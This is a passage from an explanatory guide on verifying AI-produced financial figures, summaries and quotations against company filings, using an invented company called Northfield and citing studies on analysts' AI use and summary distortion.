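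To test this explanation, they trained a program to predict earnings from the contents of the same reports, along with company data and recent forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall after the launch, which suggests the information in the reports had not become worse. But the program relied mostly on counts, such as how many positive and negative signals a report contained. It could not check whether a particular figure was right, so Mercury may still have given analysts some wrong numbers.

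A more basic limit is that Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether the analyst had used Mercury. Some analysts who cited FactSet probably took their data from it as they had before, and some in the comparison group will have used ChatGPT. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

Analysts' choices could also bias the result in the other direction. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after the launch. If analysts turned to FactSet on their most hurried days because the new assistant was quick, those forecasts might have been worse than usual even without it. Xue and colleagues compared reports by the same analysts and found no similar change among reports that cited three rival data platforms, so a general industry trend is an unlikely explanation. These comparisons don't show why a particular analyst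 used FactSet on a particular day.

No one observed an analyst accepting a wrong answer, either. The results are equally consistent with a busy analyst who copies an AI figure without opening the source and one who checks every figure but then can't decide which of thirty figures matter.

### Stated doubts and real benefits

Many analysts and investors say they are wary of AI. Xue and colleagues cite a survey of analysts by Christ and others (2025), in which 58% were reluctant to use generative AI in their research and 55% had concerns about accuracy or bias. Only 9% said it made their forecasts more accurate. In a survey of investors by Blankespoor and others (2026), 54% of those who used AI to process information worried about its reliability and accuracy. Among those who didn't use it, 55% were sceptical or unsure that it would help them.

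These answers are evidence against the idea that finance professionals believe whatever a chatbot tells them, but they don't show what the same people do with a particular answer late in the evening during results season. The students followed the bad assistant as readily as the good one and only afterwards rated it as less accurate, which is a reason not to treat stated doubt as checking. The same caution applies to the 54% of professional investors who said in the poll described earlier that they trusted AI insights but verified them.

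Reports that cited FactSet after Mercury's launch set off less extra trading than others, by about 21% of the average. Xue and colleagues think it more likely that investors found these longer and more mixed reports harder to digest than that they discounted work they suspected a machine had helped to write. Discounting is a doubtful explanation here because a reader who sees "Source: FactSet" under a chart can't tell whether Mercury produced it. It may explain a result that Xue and colleagues cite from Bradshaw and others (2026), who found a weaker market response to AI-generated reports by non-professional analysts.

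There is also good evidence that access to AI tools improves forecast accuracy and investment returns (Bertomeu and others, 2025; Sheng and others, 2026, both cited by Xue and colleagues). Most research of this kind is on general products such as ChatGPT, which analysts tend to use for routine jobs like summarising text. These findings don't contradict the results for Mercury, because a tool that reduces the amount of reading could easily have a different effect from one that adds to it.

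The experiments with deliberately wrong advice also show large benefits from correct advice. The people who most needed help benefited most from Greubel and colleagues' chatbot. Among those who invested 66 units or less, 28.1% chose the better fund without advice, compared with 74.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted it.

A chatbot that was wrong half the time still slightly improved people's results in Shaw and Nave's first study. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 45.8% for those who worked alone. If people had followed it just as readily at any level of accuracy, it would have needed to be right only about 36% of the time for them to match those who worked alone. By the same calculation, the neutral chatbot in the fund choice would have needed to promote the better fund about 55% of the time.

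Those break-even points are low because the alternative was a person's unaided attempt, which was often wrong too. Someone who wants Northfield's operating margin has a better alternative, because they can calculate it from two numbers in the annual report.

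## How to check a figure

Checking takes time, so it makes sense to decide how much to check before you open a filing. A check is worth doing when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the check. That expected loss is the chance that the figure is wrong, times the chance that the check would catch the error, times the loss if the error stands.

### How much checking pays

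Suppose a person's time is worth $60 an hour, so that each minute of checking costs $1. With some invented but reasonable numbers, the rule gives these results:

| Figure | Chance of error | Loss if it stands | Chance of catching it | Expected saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background figure in an internal note | 3% | $50 | 90% | $1.35 | $5 |
| Figure in a published headline | 3% | $3,000 | 90% | $81 | $5 |
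| Margin behind a $10,000 share purchase | 10% | $500 | 90% | $45 | $10 |

A five-minute check is worthwhile for the headline figure but not for the background figure. The headline check would be worthwhile even if the system got only one such figure in 500 wrong. For the trade, I assume that the wrong margin leads the investor to overpay by 5% of the purchase. On these assumptions, the ten-minute check is worthwhile for purchases above about $2,200, and a shorter check makes more sense for someone buying $500 of shares.

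The loss from an error should include the harm to other people. A reporter who publishes a wrong headline may only have to issue a correction, but readers can trade on the headline, as some probably did with Roadzen.

Background figures also come in groups, and a whole group is wrong if the system opened the wrong year's report. Checking the date on the report's cover takes a few seconds and catches this error for all of them, so it can be worthwhile even when checking each figure isn't.

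*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar rule, measured in minutes of work. In its main example, an error in an AI draft takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but ten hours to fix if it gets out. If a draft contains an error, the first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, and finding it saves 590 minutes. The expected saving is therefore about 118 minutes per draft with an error, so the first minute of checking saves time on average if more than about one draft in 118 (0.85%) contains an error.

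The chance of error is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it depends on where the figure appears in the report. Markelevich (2025) describes a test in which an LLM looked for 26 measures in 5,000 American annual reports. When the model read the reports as web pages, it was wrong on 14.7% of figures from the main statements and 28.5% of those from the notes. The model is probably out of date, so the gap between the two rates is more useful than the rates themselves.

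A run of correct answers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. An investor who has checked 20 figures and found no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. By the formula Lijo uses, the investor would need to check about 300 similar figures in a row without finding a mistake to bring that limit below 1%.

Someone unsure how common errors are does better to guess too high. In Lijo's example, a person who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 34 minutes per draft on average, after counting the time saved by checking less, compared with about seven minutes for a person who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are. Both figures apply when errors are common enough that even the person who underestimates them does some checking.

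Asking an AI for a simple figure may save no time if the answer has to be checked. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the time lawyers must spend verifying AI output offsets much of its benefit. Northfield's operating margin is an extreme case, because a full check means finding two numbers and dividing them, which is the same work as calculating the margin without AI. An investor who needs only that margin might as well start with the annual report.

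### Restate the question

Suppose a chatbot says, "Northfield's revenue grew by 5.9% last year, and its operating margin was 9.5%." The correct figures are 7.3% and 7.5%, but the person checking doesn't know them yet.

The first step, before looking anything up, is to write out the question with the company, period, measure, unit and basis. For Northfield, the question asks for total revenue for the year ended 31 January 2026 and its percentage growth from the restated figure for the year ended 31 January 2025. The margin is operating income as a percentage of revenue, as reported under GAAP.

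Even a word as simple as "revenue" can be ambiguous. A writer for XBRL International, the body behind the tagging standard, asked the same question about where revenue had increased and got five different results. The tagging system has several concepts for revenue and the question didn't specify one, so the LLM guessed which to use.

Restating the question shows that the chatbot's answer doesn't specify whether the margin is reported or adjusted, or which version of last year's revenue it uses. The checker then knows what to look for, but still has to establish that 5.9% and 9.5% are wrong. If the original question was vague, asking a more precise one is usually quicker than checking the answer.

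### Trace each number to the company's filing

Tracing a figure means finding each number behind it in its source. The Northfield answer depends on this year's revenue, last year's revenue and operating income. If the chatbot doesn't state these, a checker who knows this year's revenue can often calculate the other two from the percentages. Growth of 5.9% to 1,284,600 implies that last year's revenue was between about 1,212,500 and 1,213,600, depending on how the percentage was rounded. A margin of 9.5% implies operating income of about 122,000.

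The source should be the company's own filing, because a news page or data site may have copied the number wrongly or never updated it. For an American company, readers can type its name or ticker symbol into the search bar on the SEC's home page, as the SEC's *Using EDGAR to Research Investments* explains, and open the latest 10-K. They should also look for an amended version, which EDGAR lists as a 10-K/A.

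Every 10-K follows the same order of topics. According to the SEC's investor guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the audited statements and their notes are in Item 8, and management's account of the results is in Item 7. Reported figures should come from Item 8. If the company also gives an adjusted figure, it must show how that figure differs from the closest GAAP figure.

Checking a figure starts with finding the right row and column, before reading the number. If a chatbot gives Northfield's operating income as 121,900, a search of the company's filings will find that number, because Northfield publishes it as adjusted operating income. But the row labelled "Operating income" in the income statement gives 96,400, so a reader who starts there will see that the chatbot used a different measure.

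Both years' figures should come from the same table in the latest report, where the heading or a footnote marks revenue for the year ended 31 January 2025 as "restated". A checker who took that year's revenue from last year's report would wrongly approve the 5.9%.

Checking a figure also means reading its units, usually given as "in thousands" or "in millions" under the table's title. They may be on an earlier page than the number, because tables can run over several pages and some companies state the units once at the start of the accounts.

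Readers can check a surprising filing cited by an AI against the company's full list of filings for that period. Because the list is complete, it can show that a filing doesn't exist, which a failed search can't. edgar.tools' *AI hallucination in investment research*, a vendor's test of its own software, uses the example of an 8-K from May 2026 in which Apple supposedly suspended its dividend. Apple had filed only two 8-Ks in the previous 90 days, both in April and neither about a dividend.

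Tracing a figure to the filing confirms what the company reported, but not that the company was right. The SEC sets the rules for filings but does not vouch for their accuracy. The auditor's report, also in Item 8, shows whether the auditor had reservations.

### Why a quotation or a second chatbot isn't enough

Many products now quote the line that a figure came from. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested how much this proves, using 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings. Ten small open models had to give a page number and an exact quotation containing their figure, and a program checked whether the quotation was on the page. In the basic version of the test, 944 of the 10,000 answers passed this check but gave the wrong figure.

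Errors of scale or unit made up 57% of these wrong answers. Another 30% used the right line but the wrong period or column, and the remaining 13% gave the wrong item. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. The model quoted the correct line, which contained four figures, but gave −2,874 instead of 3,145. Larger models would make fewer such mistakes, but confirming that the quotation is genuine wouldn't reveal the ones they did make.

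Asking the chatbot to find support for its figure can make things worse, because it may well find a line that contains a wrong number. When Nandula's models failed the check and tried again, they got more answers right overall, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell. It rose significantly for four of the ten models.

Asking a second chatbot doesn't solve the problem either, because it can miss the same information. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four LLMs search the same passages from 15,600 annual reports for loan conditions with a numerical limit, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Other LLMs then read a sample of the reports in full. They confirmed a limit in 138 of the 140 cases where all four models had found one, but they also found a limit in about 5% of the reports where all four had found none.

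All the sampled misses came from something the four models shared, such as the rules that selected their passages. Agreement among the models was good evidence that a limit existed but weaker evidence that nothing was missing. Two chatbots that open Northfield's fiscal 2025 report will agree on revenue of 1,212,500, but neither will mention the restatement in a report it hasn't opened.

### Recompute outside the chat

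Next, redo the calculation in a calculator or spreadsheet, using the numbers from the filing:

- Growth: (1,284,600 − 1,197,300) ÷ 1,197,300 = 7.3%
- Margin: 96,400 ÷ 1,284,600 = 7.5%

Any recalculation should use the traced numbers. Repeating the chatbot's sums with its own inputs gives 5.9% and 9.5% again, because its arithmetic was correct. That check can't catch either error, so by the rule above it isn't worth even a minute.

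The checker should round only at the end. Starting from revenue rounded to $1.28 billion and $1.20 billion gives growth of 6.7%, which looks like a third answer to the same question. Working outside the chat also keeps the chatbot's earlier mistakes out of the calculation.

### Reconcile the numbers with one another

Reconciling a figure means checking it against other numbers it must agree with. For example, the revenues of Northfield's two divisions, 812,300 and 472,300, should add up to its total revenue of 1,284,600, and they do. Real accounts may also include a line for head office or one that removes sales between divisions, and rounding can leave a difference of one in the last digit.

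The prior-year figures in this year's report should also match those in last year's report. Northfield's two figures for fiscal 2025 revenue differ by 15,200, and a note in the new report should explain the gap. The company might have corrected an error, changed an accounting policy or excluded from revenue a business that it was selling. A checker who knows about the gap can see where the 5.9% came from.

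The adjusted figure needs the same check. Northfield's reconciliation table lists both reported and adjusted operating income. Dividing each by revenue gives margins of 7.5% and 9.5%, which shows that the chatbot gave the adjusted margin.

A mismatch doesn't always mean that the AI made a mistake. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test that uses tagged data from 43 American companies, left out any company whose own data failed basic tests, such as whether assets equalled liabilities plus equity. These failures came from restatements and differences in tagging. A checker who finds a mismatch should look in the notes for an explanation before calling either number wrong.

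### Use the tags

The last step in reconciling a figure is to compare it with its XBRL tag. RCpedia's *SEC Filings* (2023) notes that recent 10-Ks on EDGAR have a view that highlights the tagged numbers. Clicking a number opens a box with its concept, period and scale. In this format the tag is attached to the printed number itself, so the tag won't help much in catching a misprint. It is most useful for confirming what a number measures, in which units and for which dates.

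Tags also make it easier to spot a restatement. The SEC runs a free data service, described in *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, that lists every value a company has filed under one tag. Anyone can open the list without a password, using a web address that contains the company's ten-digit EDGAR number and the name of the tag. For the year ended 31 January 2025, Northfield's list would show 1,212,500,000 from the old report and 1,197,300,000 from the new one, with the date of each filing.

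The service has gaps that can mislead a careful user. It includes only standard tags that apply to the whole company, so it would not have Northfield's Professional or Consumer revenue, or anything under a tag the company created itself. If a company switches from one standard revenue tag to another, its history under the old tag ends at the switch.

Each entry's fiscal year label refers to the filing, so last year's revenue in this year's report has this year's label. The start and end dates show which period the figure covers. Another part of the service compares all companies by calendar year, matching each company's fiscal year to the closest calendar year. It would put Northfield's fiscal 2026 under 2025.

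Tagged data reduces some errors much more than others. In the study that Markelevich describes, scale errors affected 5.8% of figures when the model read web pages and 0.1% when it had tagged data, which gives amounts in plain dollars. Lugo reports in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* that the overall error rate fell only from 15.75% to 9.19%. Once the model had the filing, it rarely invented figures. More often it took a real number from the wrong line, and a person reading a list of tags can make the same mistake.

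### When there are no tags

The SEC first required tags in 2009, so older filings don't have them. Figures in earnings releases generally have no tags, and adjusted measures usually have none anywhere. If an AI gives a figure for "operating income" that has no tag in the 10-K, it may well be an adjusted one. Companies listed in the European Union tag their annual reports but generally not their half-year reports, and many private companies publish accounts only as a PDF.

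In these cases, readers can get the document from the company's own website or an official register, and rely more on the other checks. They can add up the subtotals by hand and compare the figure with the same period's column in the following report, if there is one. They can also check the scale by comparing the amount with something whose size is known. For example, Northfield couldn't have revenue of $1.28 trillion with a few thousand employees.

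EDGAR's full-text search helps with untagged documents. It covers filings since 2001 and their attachments, according to the SEC's *Full-Text Search Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, so it can find earnings releases. A reader can put the exact phrase in quotation marks, such as "adjusted operating income", and limit the search by company, form and date. Results appear in order of relevance, so without a date limit the first one may be years old.

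More figures from US companies could soon lack a tagged source. The SEC has proposed letting companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports, a plan that was still pending when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) appeared in late November. A company that chose half-yearly reports would no longer file 10-Qs for its first and third quarters. Readers might then be able to trace those quarters' figures only to a press release.

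### Test plausibility, then write it down

Comparing the answer with earlier periods can help reveal a mistake. Northfield's margin was 7.0% in fiscal 2025, so a margin of 9.5% would mean that operating income rose by 45% while revenue grew by about 6%. That can happen, for instance after a year of unusual costs, but it is surprising enough to justify rechecking the income statement.

Growth of 5.9% does not look suspicious, and comparing it with other toolmakers would not help, because both 5.9% and 7.3% are ordinary rates for a company of this kind. Plausibility tests are good at finding large errors but rarely catch small ones. They can also cast doubt on a correct figure, since real results are sometimes surprising. A strange number is therefore a reason to check the filing before rejecting the answer.

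The last step is to record the source, the page and the time of the check, so that a colleague can repeat it in a minute. A note for Northfield might read: "Revenue up 7.3%, from 1,197,300 (restated) to 1,284,600, $ thousands. 10-K for year to 31 January 2026, income statement, p. 52. Checked 4 December, 14:10."

Timing matters because filings can stop being reliable. A company that discovers an error in its past accounts must disclose it under Item 4.02 of an 8-K, and the corrected accounts may come much later, as the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* explains. Before reusing an old figure, readers can check the company's later 8-Ks for that item. They can also check for Item 5.03, which covers changes to the fiscal year, because these can make two periods impossible to compare directly.

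### Which step catches which error

The two errors in the Northfield answer are fairly hard to catch. This table includes them and some others from the earlier list. "Recompute" here means repeating the calculation with the answer's own numbers.

| Error in the answer | Trace | Recompute | Reconcile | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5.9%, from unrestated revenue | Only if both years come from the new report | No | Yes | No |
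| Margin of 9.5%, from adjusted income | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Margin of 11.9%, from Professional revenue alone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue down 6.8%, from swapped columns | Yes | No | Yes, from the dates in the tags | No |
| Revenue of $1.28 trillion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Margin "rose by 0.5%" instead of 0.5 points | No | Yes | No | No |
| Invented Consumer revenue of 441,000 for fiscal 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |

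Tracing a figure to its source catches the most errors, so it should get most of the checking time. It is also the only check that catches the invented figure. But it works only when the checker reads the table properly, and a quick trace can go wrong, as in the example of the unrestated revenue.

### Consensus estimates

A consensus estimate can't be traced to the company's SEC filings, as edgar.tools points out, because it comes from analysts at banks and brokers. Data companies such as FactSet, LSEG and Bloomberg each collect forecasts and calculate their own average. These averages can differ because the companies include different analysts or drop old forecasts at different times. "Analysts expected revenue of $1,275 million" is therefore incomplete without the source of the estimate, the number of forecasts it includes and its date.

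The age of a forecast can affect whether a result counts as a beat or a miss. Suppose five analysts forecast Northfield's revenue at 1,262,000, 1,270,000, 1,275,000, 1,279,000 and 1,289,000. The average is 1,275,000, so actual revenue of 1,284,600 is a beat. If the data also include a sixth forecast of 1,339,000, made months ago and never updated, the average rises to about 1,285,700 and the same revenue becomes a miss.

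With all six forecasts included, the median, or middle value, would be 1,277,000, so Northfield would still have beaten it. When the average and the median lead to different headlines, revenue is best described as roughly in line with expectations.

The estimate to use is the one that stood just before the results came out. Analysts revise their forecasts after an announcement, and many websites soon switch to the next quarter. An AI system that searches a week later can easily find a real estimate for the wrong period.

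The estimate must also be on the same basis as the result. Analysts often adopt companies' own measures, which leave out "special" items, according to the Reynolds Center's *Find what's missing*. If analysts forecast Northfield's adjusted operating income at 118,000, the adjusted result of 121,900 beat the forecast. Comparing the forecast with the reported operating income of 96,400 would wrongly show that the company missed it by 18%.

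If the provider's page isn't available, readers can still test the estimate by calculating the growth it implies, as in the Roadzen case, or by finding a second provider that collects forecasts itself. Some companies, especially in Europe, publish a consensus on their investor pages, along with the number of analysts. Readers can also compare the estimate with management's own guidance, which can usually be traced to an earlier earnings release. If none of these checks works, it is best to leave the estimate out.

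### Five minutes for a private investor

An investor who wants to check the Northfield answer before buying a modest number of shares could do this:

1. Write down the question with the year-end date and the word "reported" (30 seconds).
2. Find the company on EDGAR, open the latest 10-K and go to the income statement. Copy revenue and operating income for both years from that one table, with the units (two minutes).
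3. Calculate the growth rate and both years' margins on a phone (one minute).
4. Read the column headings and any footnote attached to those rows, looking for "restated". If the answer still differs from the AI's, search the report for "adjusted" (one minute).
5. Save the link, the page number and the date (30 seconds).

This would correct both figures. It leaves out the tags, last year's report and the comparison with other companies, which are less important for a plainly labelled total. Five minutes won't be enough for a figure that comes from the notes or combines several filings, so the investor has to spend longer or decide without that figure.

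### On a deadline

A reporter covering results usually has to work from the earnings release, taken from the company's website or the 8-K it is attached to. The tables at the back are safer to use than the opening paragraphs, which often lead with adjusted figures.

A reporter with time for only one check should choose the figure in the headline or the one that looks oddest. Lijo planted single errors in AI-written briefs about three companies' results and gave an AI reviewer a limited number of look-ups. With one look-up, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors, about twice as many as it would have by choosing a line at random. With three it caught 48%, and with nine, enough to cover every line, it caught them all. The experiment didn't test people, but it supports doing one well-chosen check when there is no time for nine.

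For Northfield, the reporter should take a minute or two to confirm the year-end date, the units and whether the headline number is labelled "reported" or "adjusted", then calculate growth from the two columns in the release. If the story calls the result a "beat" or a "miss", it should name the provider of the estimate, but the first version can leave that comparison out. Unchecked figures can wait for the next update.

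When the 10-K appears, the reporter should compare it with the published story, starting with the headline figure and last year's column.

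## How to check a summary or a conclusion

A summary can mislead readers about a company even when its figures pass every check. Suppose that at the start of June 2025 Northfield bought Harrow Blades, a maker of saw blades, and that Harrow brought in 61,100 of Northfield's 1,284,600 in revenue (both in thousands of dollars). The statement "Northfield's revenue grew by 7.3%" is true, but without Harrow, revenue would have grown by only 2.2%, to 1,223,500. A reader who sees only the 7.3% will probably think demand for Northfield's tools is growing much faster than it is.

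Tracing the numbers and redoing the sum can't show that a summary has left out a second sentence the reader needs, because the sentence it does include contains no error.

### How often a summary changes the verdict

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such omissions matter. The study used 300 management discussions (the part of a quarterly report where executives explain the results) and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies. An LLM reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

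Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read each full text and each summary and estimated the chances of three outcomes over the next quarter: the shares would lose more than 5% (bearish), gain more than 5% (bullish) or do neither (neutral). Each model judged each text three times, and the researchers averaged its estimates.

The decision-flip rate is the share of documents for which the most likely label changes when the model reads the summary instead of the full text. Suppose the model rates the full text 20% bearish, 50% neutral and 30% bullish, and the summary 10%, 40% and 50%. The most likely label has changed from neutral to bullish, so the document counts as a flip. A change from bearish to bullish would count the same.

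The models' verdicts vary a little even on an identical text, so Lee and colleagues also had them reread the full documents. These are the flip rates, averaged over the two models:

| What the models read the second time | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep qualifying facts | 21.2% | 22.1% |
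| One of two such summaries, chosen by checking both against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Some flips will have been close calls, where a small change was enough to switch the label. On average, a plain summary of a filing moved about 15 percentage points of probability from one label to another, compared with 5 points for rereading. That shift is noticeable but usually not enough to reverse the label. Flips were still well above the rereading rate when summaries had 40 bullet points instead of 20.

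*Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026), a newsletter for investors, misstates the study's own findings. It describes the flips as changes "from buy to sell or sell to buy", leaving out every change to or from neutral. A reader would conclude that summarising reverses the advice on a quarter to a third of stocks, which the study does not show.

### Which facts go missing

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had an LLM split the filings into single facts and label each one. Some were headline facts, such as a rise in revenue. Others qualified a headline with a comparison, a caveat, an offsetting item, a cause, or a sign that something would happen only once. These qualifying facts made up 25% of the source but only 9% of the plain summaries. Summaries of earnings calls lost less, because the calls were shorter and more of their facts fitted into the same space.

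For example, Lockheed Martin, the US defence company, said on a call that Golden Dome, a possible new source of work, was too uncertain to put a number on. Management also warned that older programmes, on which the company had already taken losses, might still cause trouble. One summary reduced this to "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and left out the warning. Another kept both the uncertainty and the warning. Gemini rated the full transcript and the second summary neutral, but the first summary bullish.

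The researchers then put the missing qualifying facts back into the summaries that had flipped the verdict. This restored the original verdict for 37% of the filings. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it for 16–19%, so any extra material might have produced roughly half of the recovery. Losing qualifying facts is therefore an important cause of distortion, but probably not the only one, because nearly two-thirds of the verdicts stayed flipped.

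The verdict also depends on which model writes the summary. Some models made the verdicts more bearish and others more bullish. Any two of the four models led to the same verdict on only about three-quarters of the documents.

### Asking for a better summary

A better request reduced the damage to filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. It told the model to keep whatever gives each point its meaning, such as last year's figure, management's guidance or an offsetting cost. It also told the model that somebody would make an investment judgment from the summary, which should lead to the same judgment as the source. The test can't show how much each instruction helped. For earnings calls, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

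Simply asking for accuracy may not help. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that asking for faithful summaries made LLMs more likely to stretch a study's conclusions beyond the people or conditions it covered. Claude models did not show this tendency. A user asking about Northfield would do better to write: "For each point, include any acquisition, one-off item, comparison or condition that changes what it means."

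In the most elaborate version of the test, an AI agent compared two summaries by different models. Where they disagreed, it searched the source and chose the summary that overstated less. This brought the flip rate for filings down to 19.5%, but the difference from 21.2% was not statistically significant. Readers can also compare two summaries to find where to start checking the source, although this won't reveal anything that both leave out.

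### Whether people are misled in the same way

The readers in this study were models, so its flip rates don't show how often a summary would change a person's mind. Lee and colleagues also told the models to ignore the share price and anything they knew about the company. An analyst who follows Northfield will remember the Harrow purchase when a summary omits it, but somebody new to the company won't know it happened.

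Some evidence suggests that summaries steer people's attention. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) describes a field experiment in which some investors received AI summaries of annual reports during conference calls. Companies with summaries got 46% more questions, and the questions followed the topics in the summaries more closely. That is good for participation, but investors may not ask about an acquisition that the summary leaves out.

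Summaries can also affect what people do. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked three experienced investors to pick stocks using only a morning market briefing. The investors made an average of 1.36 decisions to sell with journalists' briefings, but only 0.56 or 0.96 with AI-written ones, depending on how the system chose the stocks to cover. Yet all three predicted price movements more accurately with the AI versions. Three people are too few to settle anything, but the result suggests that a summary can shift readers' decisions without making them worse. MIT News cites another study, in which investors who received GPT-4o's summaries of earnings calls earned higher returns than those who did not.

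### Checking a summary claim by claim

The same ideas work as a procedure that a person can follow with the source open:

1. Split the summary into separate claims. "Revenue grew on strong demand" contains two.
2. Mark each claim as a fact, a comparison, a cause or a forecast.
3. Find the passage that each claim came from.
4. Read the text around it, including at least the whole paragraph and any footnote.
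5. Search the rest of the source for offsetting items, one-off items and changed definitions.
6. Ask whether the conclusion survives.

The marks show which checks each statement needs. A fact needs the numerical checks described in the previous section. A comparison needs those checks too, and both sides must cover the same business, use the same definition and span the same length of time. For a cause, the reader should find out who gave the explanation and what supports it. For a forecast, the reader should find out who made it and what conditions it depends on.

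When reading the surrounding text, it helps to compare how certain the summary and the source are. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a checklist for this, which covers whether a summary has dropped words like "may" or "suggests" and whether it presents a tentative idea as established. Earnings calls need particular care because executives often hedge informally, with phrases like "I think" or "we'll have to see". In a test on Japanese medical videos, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries tended to remove this kind of spoken hesitation, while formal expressions of doubt survived better.

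The fifth step is the easiest to skip because no claim in the summary prompts it. FutureSearch's *How to Summarize Earnings Releases with AI Without Missing What Matters*, an account of one investor's tests, found that LLMs missed important but dull details while picking up ones that seemed interesting. Useful search terms include "acquisition", "excluding", "partially offset", "one-time", "reclassified" and "we now define". The last two can reveal that a company has moved products between divisions or changed how it counts customers, so that this year's figure is no longer comparable with last year's.

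Companies word things differently, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the information is missing. For the claim that matters most, reading the whole section on that subject is safer. Asking an AI to look for omissions is a weak substitute. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that, in tests on clinical notes, an AI judge detected 13% to 26% of omissions, depending on its instructions.

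Few people will do all this for 20 bullet points. It is quicker to check the two or three claims that would change the conclusion if they were wrong or incomplete.

### A Northfield summary, checked

Suppose a chatbot produces this summary of Northfield's annual report: "Revenue grew by 7.3% to $1,284.6 million, driven by strong demand for professional tools. The operating margin widened from 7.0% to 7.5%. Revenue will grow by a further 4% to 6% in fiscal 2027. The business is gaining momentum."

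The last sentence is the conclusion. The others contain five claims, shown here with what a reader would find in the report (amounts in thousands of dollars):

| Claim | Kind | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $1,284.6 million | Fact | Nothing that changes it |
| It grew by 7.3% | Comparison | Harrow Blades contributed 61,100 this year and nothing last year |
| Strong demand for professional tools drove the growth | Cause | Management gives the acquisition as the main reason and demand as a smaller one |
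| The margin widened from 7.0% to 7.5% | Comparison | Operating income includes a gain of 6,200 from the sale of a warehouse |
| Revenue will grow by 4% to 6% | Forecast | Management "expects" this, with a full year of Harrow and steady orders from retailers |

Northfield's organic growth, meaning growth without acquisitions, was 2.2%. Harrow supplied 70% of the increase in revenue. That growth is real, but Northfield paid for it and can't repeat it next year without buying something else.

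The margin is harder to judge. Without the warehouse gain, it would have been 7.0%, the same as last year. But Northfield's reconciliation also lists 31,700 of unusual costs, and removing only the gain would be one-sided too. The reader needs the adjusted margin for both years to tell whether the underlying business became more profitable.

The forecast also depends partly on Harrow, which Northfield owned for eight months of fiscal 2026. Four more months at the same rate would add about 30,600, or 2.4% of revenue, so forecast growth of 4% to 6% implies organic growth of roughly 1.6% to 3.6%.

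The claim that "the business is gaining momentum" is unsupported. Gaining momentum would mean that organic growth had sped up, and the summary doesn't include last year's rate to compare with this year's 2.2%. A fairer and shorter summary would be: "Revenue grew by 7.3%, or 2.2% without Harrow Blades, bought in June. Management expects 4% to 6% growth next year, including a full year of Harrow."

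### Quotations in news copy

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The paper corrected the article on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), the editors wrote that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

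An invented quotation of this kind is hard to notice because it can reasonably describe what the person thinks. Ordinary editing may not catch it. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, found 26 faulty quotations in a book that had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

A reporter can check a quote by searching the transcript for the exact words, then confirming the speaker and the date. For an earnings call, the reporter should also read the question and the full answer. If an analyst asks whether demand is "collapsing" and the chief executive replies that it is "a bit softer", a summary can easily attribute the stronger word to the chief executive. If the transcript looks doubtful, the reporter can settle the wording by listening to the recording.

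An answer can also leave out who said something, which is harder to notice. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM with reporting questions about a collection of documents on the US dispute over TikTok. Of 40 answers, 12 had unsupported content. A few contained fabricated quotations, but more often the tools added an interpretation or stated someone's opinion as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. The sample was small and the products have since changed, so the type of error matters more than the exact rate.

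Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to check who made each claim, and whether the document argues for it or only mentions the subject. For example, a transcript is enough to confirm that Northfield's chief executive said demand was strong, but confirming that demand was strong requires orders, sales volumes or other evidence independent of the chief executive's opinion.

### Causes in news copy

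"Northfield's shares fell after its results" describes the order of events, but most readers will think it explains the fall. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) cites research by Joshi and others, who found that LLMs also infer causes from the order in which a text presents events.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) lists three marks of a careful answer about causes: an acknowledgement that the evidence is insufficient, specific obstacles such as other possible explanations, and a proposal for a further check. An editor can look for the same three things in a sentence in a story. For Northfield, other explanations might include a fall in the whole market or bad news from a rival toolmaker. The editor could then check whether the shares fell within minutes of the release and whether other toolmakers' shares fell too.

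If the cause is still uncertain, the story can give only the timing, or it can attribute the explanation ("analysts blamed weak organic growth") if the analysts did say so. The same rule applies to the company's own explanations, which executives have a reason to make flattering.

### Buy or sell conclusions

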